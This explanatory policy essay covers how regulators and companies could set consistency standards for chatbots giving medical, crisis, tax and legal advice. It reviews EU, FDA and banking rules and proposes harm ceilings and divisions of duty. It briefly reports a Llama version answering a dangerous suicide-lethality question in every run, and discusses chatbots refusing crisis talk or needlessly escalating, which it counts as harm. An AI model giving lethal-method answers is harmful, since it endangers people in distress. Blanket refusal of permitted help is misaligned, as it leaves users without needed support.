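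Whether a chatbot counts as high-risk depends mainly on the use its provider intends. The Act's list of stand-alone uses includes emergency patient triage, credit scoring and tools that help judges interpret the law. It doesn't include a tax helper for the public or a general assistant that people happen to ask about chest pain. But a company that turns a general chatbot into a triage tool can take on the provider's duties, so a European clinic might be responsible for the consistency of a model it cannot inspect. The Commission issued draft guidelines on classification at about the same time as the amendment, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and the final version may settle some borderline cases.

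In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. The maker can file a predetermined change control plan with its application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their effects. Once the agency has authorised the device and its plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

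This suits a maker that controls the model, but it works badly if another company can replace the model, because the maker can't describe a change it doesn't know about. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked the public how device makers should detect and evaluate such changes.

Companies sell most mental-health apps as wellness products, which FDA has neither reviewed nor authorised, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a background paper for the agency's outside advisers. When the advisers met in November 2025, their chair began by excluding broadly available AI tools from the discussion (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). By September 29, 2026, the agency had authorised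 no generative AI product for a mental-health condition, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page published by an app company.

At an earlier meeting in 2024, the same committee suggested that applications report repeatability and reproducibility alongside error rates, but it did not specify what levels would be acceptable. It also suggested that labels might warn patients that outputs are not reproducible.

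The FDA's latest step is a discussion paper from August 2026. It proposes ten kinds of test for the finished product, according to a consultancy's summary, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). One covers repeated runs, paraphrases and long conversations. The agency would also count needless escalation as harm, so a chatbot could not pass by referring every user to hospital.

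Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* doesn't discuss how device makers should work out the requirements behind their pass marks, which arguably ought to come first. The paper's official page says it is not even draft guidance. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says a formal policy could take months or years.

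The paper's most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this trade because a study before launch measures one frozen model version, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the advisers in 2025 that makers should have to analyse drift before authorisation, since the agency too often approves first and finds problems later. Abrams has the better case for testing repeatability before launch, because a maker can run the same question thousands of times in a few days. But only later monitoring can show what the next update does.

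In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk for US banks with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance recommends testing models before use and monitoring them afterwards, including models from vendors who keep their code secret. It isn't enforceable, and it doesn't cover bank chatbots, because a footnote excludes generative AI as too new and fast-moving. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the general expectations for risk management at banks still apply to generative AI, and that the regulators plan to ask for public comments on the subject.

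Lawyers have a professional duty to check AI output as thoroughly as the task requires, according to the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024). People who put a legal question directly to a chatbot have no lawyer checking the answer. Some state laws regulate consumer products. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for messages about suicide, including referral to a crisis service, but it sets no limit on how often the protocol may fail.

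### Thresholds borrowed from other fields

Other fields have numerical thresholds for reliability, and the most familiar come from clinical measurement. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) calls an intraclass correlation between 0.75 and 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. Researchers use these bands to judge whether a measurement, such as the angle of a joint, distinguishes between patients well enough.

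Car makers apply a stricter rule to the gauges that check their parts. The Automotive Industry Action Group's manual on measurement systems compares the standard deviation that comes from the gauge and its operators with the total standard deviation of the readings. It treats a share under 10% as generally acceptable and a share over 30% as unacceptable, with the range between depending on the use. The intraclass correlation compares variances instead. At a correlation of 0.9, the border of "excellent" in clinical use, error accounts for 10% of the variance. Its standard deviation is therefore about 32% of the total (the square root of 0.1), which is over the manual's 30% limit.

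A common target for blood tests is to keep the laboratory's random error below half of the natural variation within one person. At exactly half, the error increases the total variation by only about 12%, because √(1 + 0.5²) is about 1.12. This target makes sense for a substance whose level rises and falls in a healthy body. But the right advice for a fixed description of chest pain has no natural variation, so the same rule can't set a limit for how much a chatbot's answers may vary.

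US laboratories also have to analyse samples sent by outside examiners, and they usually pass if four results out of five fall within a set limit. That pass mark is reasonable for an occasional check on top of daily quality control, but it would be too low for a triage line, where one caller in five could get unsafe advice.

The intraclass correlation has a more basic problem, which a small calculation shows. Suppose half of a test set describes emergencies, which a chatbot should give an urgency of 9, and the other half describes minor complaints, which should get a 2. The chatbot always rates the minor complaints correctly, but in a share e of its runs it rates an emergency as 2. The variance between questions is then 12.25(1 − e)², the average variance between runs is 24.5e(1 − e), and the correlation simplifies to

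(1 − e) ÷ (1 + e)

| Emergency runs rated as minor | Intraclass correlation | Koo and Li's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | Excellent |
| 5% | 0.90 | Excellent |
| 14% | 0.75 | Good |

A chatbot could earn the top label while telling one in 20 people with an emergency that their problem was minor. The correlation stays high because the questions differ so much from one another. If the chatbot rated one kind of stroke as minor in every run, that question would add nothing to the variance between runs. The measure still serves its original purpose, which here is checking whether a chatbot can rank symptoms reliably.

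### Whether people are the right yardstick

Clinicians disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, Jackson and colleagues (2017) had 49 pathologists examine the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart.

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Cancer confined to the milk ducts | 84% | 79% |
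| Abnormal cells that are not cancer | 53% | 43% |
| Harmless | 84% | 77% |

The pathologists agreed well on clear cases and poorly on the one category between harmless and cancerous. For emergency triage, *Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index* (Mirhaghi et al., 2015) pooled 19 studies of a five-level scale and found an agreement of 0.79, mostly measured with versions of kappa that give partial credit for near misses. Psychiatric diagnosis can be much less reliable. In the field trials for DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, clinicians who separately interviewed the same patients had a kappa of only 0.28 for major depression.

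Kopka and colleagues measured kappas from 0.65 to 0.97 between runs of the OpenAI model versions described earlier, a range that includes the kappas found for triage nurses. The comparison is rough, because the models chose between three options for written cases and the nurses used five levels.

The choice of human benchmark also matters. Running one model twice is like having one pathologist read the same case twice, but a patient who calls a nurse line twice will usually reach two different nurses. For the patient, the fair comparison is agreement between clinicians, which is lower than a single clinician's agreement with their own earlier answers and therefore easier for a chatbot to beat.

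Human performance is arguably the right standard for chatbot reliability. Someone with chest tightness at three in the morning may be choosing between a chatbot and a web search, with no doctor available. Keeping a chatbot off the market until its answers never vary protects nobody if the alternative is less consistent. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper suggests comparing open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice".

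The main argument against it is that one model's fault reaches every user at once. Suppose 2% of a million messages a year get bad advice. That is 20,000 bad answers whether they come from a thousand nurses or one chatbot, so the average harm is the same. But if the nurses' mistakes are unrelated, a second nurse will correct the first 98% of the time. If the chatbot's mistakes all involve one symptom that it always misjudges, asking it again never helps. An update can also raise the chatbot's error rate for every user at once, whereas a thousand nurses don't all get worse at the same time.

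The argument has limits. Nurses share training and guidelines, so some of their errors coincide too. A developer can also fix a chatbot for every user at once, while correcting a habit among a thousand nurses can take years. And a uniform fault may be easier to spot than scattered ones. Grok's users, for example, noticed within hours that it kept making the same points about South Africa.

Agreement between clinicians is therefore a reasonable minimum for a chatbot's average consistency, provided both get the same cases and the same options. Meeting that minimum shouldn't excuse a failure that the model repeats for everyone, so a chatbot that is as consistent as nurses overall but always misses one kind of stroke should fail.

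### Three standards, two questions

A consistency standard could require identical answers, require the same decision but allow different wording, or limit harmful answers across many runs. A crisis message and a tax question show how these three standards differ in practice.

In the first case, someone writes that they can't see a reason to keep living and asks what to do. A good answer takes them seriously, asks whether they are in immediate danger and tells them how to reach help. The chatbot can do this without using the same words each time. If the person writes again an hour later and gets the same paragraph, they may feel dismissed. Requiring identical answers to identical questions also wouldn't help someone who describes the same despair in different words.

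A stable decision is closer to what this person needs, but stability alone is not enough. In the 2026 test by Cantor and colleagues, the API version of Llama answered a very dangerous question about lethality in all 100 runs. It would pass a stability test with a perfect score but fail a test that set a limit on harmful answers.

A chatbot could stay under the ceiling on harmful answers by refusing to discuss suicide at all. It would never give out dangerous information, but it would also leave a person in distress without help. The definition of a harmful answer therefore has to include such refusals, just as the definition for triage has to include sending people to the emergency room needlessly.

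In the second case, a taxpayer made a $100,000 profit on a home they sold after 18 months because of a job transfer. Suppose the law exempts up to $250,000 of profit for people who have owned and lived in the home for two years, and a proportionate share for those who move sooner for work, as US law has long done. The taxpayer's share is 18/24 of $250,000, or $187,500, so they owe no tax on the profit.

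A chatbot might apply only the two-year rule and give a wrong answer that, at a tax rate of 15%, costs the taxpayer $15,000. If it gave that answer every time, it would pass the tests for identical answers and for stable decisions. If it gave that answer in only half its runs, it would fail both tests, although half its users would be better off.

The main objection to consistency standards is that they can favour a chatbot that is consistently wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers a yes-or-no tax question correctly in 10% of runs, and an update raises that to 60%. Agreement between two runs drops from 82% to 52%, so a rule that required 80% agreement would accept the old version and block the better one. Tax law also changes, often on January 1, and an answer that stays the same afterwards may have become wrong. A regulator who penalised every changed answer would give companies a reason to leave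 errors uncorrected.

The ceiling avoids both problems if the test has a dated answer key. It can be looser for tax than for a crisis, because US taxpayers generally have about three years to claim a refund if they overpaid. Stability still has some value for tax questions, since a couple who ask separately and get opposite answers can't tell which one to follow. An adviser who sees the model give conflicting answers to the same question knows to look it up.

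The FDA also leans away from requiring identical answers. Digital Health Insights quotes an FDA paper in which the agency doubts that methods made for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" suit generative devices.

### A proposed standard

The limits below are a proposal. No regulator has adopted them, and the numbers are matters of judgement.

| Use | Harmful answers to any one test question | If two runs often reach different decisions |
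|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk and medical emergencies | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs | Send those messages to a person or a scripted reply |
| Legal, tax and financial advice | Fewer than 1 in 100 runs | Tell the user that the answer is uncertain and suggest an adviser |

The limit applies to each question separately, so good answers to 49 questions can't offset bad answers to the fiftieth. Each question should be asked in several wordings. Disagreement among the answers leads to extra care but is never a reason to hold back an update that reduces harmful answers.

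Running a question a few thousand times can demonstrate a failure rate of about one in 1,000 at best. Published tests are much smaller. In the urology test described earlier, four of the six products gave no answer that underrated an emergency, but each had only 75 chances to make that mistake, so the result rules out only failure rates above about 4%.

A fixed limit on the rate of harmful answers also treats large and small services alike. At 1 in 1,000, a clinic that gets 500 emergency messages a year can expect one harmful answer every two years, while a service that gets a million can expect 1,000 every year. Each user faces the same risk on both, which supports a single limit, but a public authority concerned with the total number of injuries would reasonably want a lower rate from the larger service. Testing can hardly prove a rate as low as one in a million, so the larger service needs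 safeguards that work regardless of what the model answers.

### What it costs to meet a standard

Pinning a model snapshot costs least at first, but it only postpones the provider's changes, and it also preserves the snapshot's mistakes. A pinned model trained on last year's tax rules will keep applying them unless the deployer supplies the new ones with each question.

Another method is to run the question several times and take the majority answer. A more cautious method is to hand the question to a person whenever the runs disagree. The table shows how each method performs with three independent runs, assuming each run gives harmful advice with the probability in the left column and sound advice otherwise.

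| One run is harmful | Majority of three is harmful | All three agree on harmful advice | Runs disagree, so a person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.0001% | 3% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 60% | 65% | 22% | 72% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Voting across three runs nearly eliminates rare errors, but it slightly raises the error rate on questions the model usually gets wrong. This helps explain why voting did not improve accuracy for Kopka and colleagues. If a model is wrong 10% of the time on one question and 60% of the time on another, voting lowers the average error rate only from 35% to about 34%. It also triples the computing bill, and the user has to wait for the slowest run. For free text, the software must first reduce each answer to a decision, and it can make mistakes in that step too.

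Taking the majority answer from repeated runs is the wrong rule for emergencies. If one run in three recommends an ambulance, the service should treat that as a warning rather than discard it.

Handing questions over to staff removes more of the harmful answers, and its main drawback is the number of staff it requires. Between two rounds of the lung questions described earlier, 6% to 15% of answers changed in a way that could affect what a patient did. At those rates, a service with 10,000 questions a day would hand over between 600 and 1,500. If each takes ten minutes, that is 100 to 250 hours of work a day. Tax questions can wait until morning, but a service without night staff needs a safe default for crisis messages.

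Companies required to provide human oversight may be tempted to employ too few people to do it. At the FDA's meeting in November 2025, one adviser asked how to stop companies from meeting such a requirement only on paper. Chase Chick, who runs a company whose app brings in licensed counsellors, replied that the rules must require enough licensed staff for the number of users and hold the licence holders accountable.

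Neither method helps with the last row of the table, where the runs always agree and the service never calls anyone.

Scripted replies remove chance from the answer. When a detector finds signs of an emergency, the software shows a text that clinicians wrote and checked in advance. The risk is then that the detector misses an emergency and leaves the model to answer it. If the detector misses 2% of crisis messages, the model mishandles 1% of them, and these failures are unrelated, both would fail on only 0.02% of crisis messages. But a vaguely worded message is likely to defeat both, so the combined rate could be as high as 1%.

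False alarms are the other drawback. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a real crisis, and the detector catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, it will flag 98 real crises and 999 others, so about nine in ten people who see the script don't need it. Some will learn to ignore it or word their messages to avoid it. A mistake in the script also reaches everyone who sees it. The American crisis number, 988, for example, won't help someone in Britain.

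A chatbot can word its replies freely while a fixed protocol limits what it can decide. Innolitics describes this design in UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, where a language model talks to the patient under a clinician's supervision. MedTech Dive later reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so such clearances are at best rare. The design keeps decisions stable for narrow tasks such as adjusting a dose, but it won't work for a general assistant because nobody can write a protocol for every question.

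### Who should do what

Only the company that provides a model knows when it changes, and only the company that deploys it knows what its users need and what would harm them. The following division of tasks between them is also a proposal.

| Situation | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Publish how often repeated answers agree, for the exact version on offer | Define harmful answers and test the finished product |
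| Planned change | Give 60 days' notice and run both versions side by side | Test the new version before switching |
| Urgent fix | Release it at once and post a dated note within a day | Rerun the most dangerous questions that day |
| Fault | Tell customers which requests it affected | Restrict the service and contact people at risk |
| Every answer | Return the exact version that wrote it | Keep the full record for investigations |

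Keeping both versions available for a time matters more than giving long notice, because a clinic needs to compare them and stay on the old one while it tests. The notice should also cover changes to filters and safety policies, which a version number may not reflect. In a crisis service, a new refusal can do as much harm as a wrong answer. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that an outside model can influence what a medical device refuses to answer.

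Current rules put most of the burden on the deployer. In the FDA's discussion paper, the maker of the finished device must evaluate it, even if another company built the model inside. Covington reports that the agency is asking whether contracts and technical controls could help device makers respond to model updates. The agency has also suggested that model developers could file confidential information about their models, which device makers could cite. The filing could include a commitment to announce updates, but it would be voluntary, and the agency acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

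A small clinic has little power to negotiate with a company that serves millions of customers. The AI Act will partly address this by requiring suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs. This should eventually help deployers in Europe, but only for high-risk uses. Elsewhere, large buyers such as hospital groups and insurers are probably better placed than a clinic to make notice and overlap a condition of purchase.

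With a general consumer chatbot, one company is responsible for both columns of the table, and no clinic is involved when someone asks about chest pain. Providers should therefore test emergency and crisis questions in the chat product itself, many times each, publish the rate of harmful answers with the date and version, and let outsiders check the figures. In 2025, two speakers from MIT urged the FDA to require testing interfaces through which researchers, clinicians and patients could simulate crises. The same kind of interface would suit consumer products, but it would have to give testers access to the chat product with its system prompt and filters in place.
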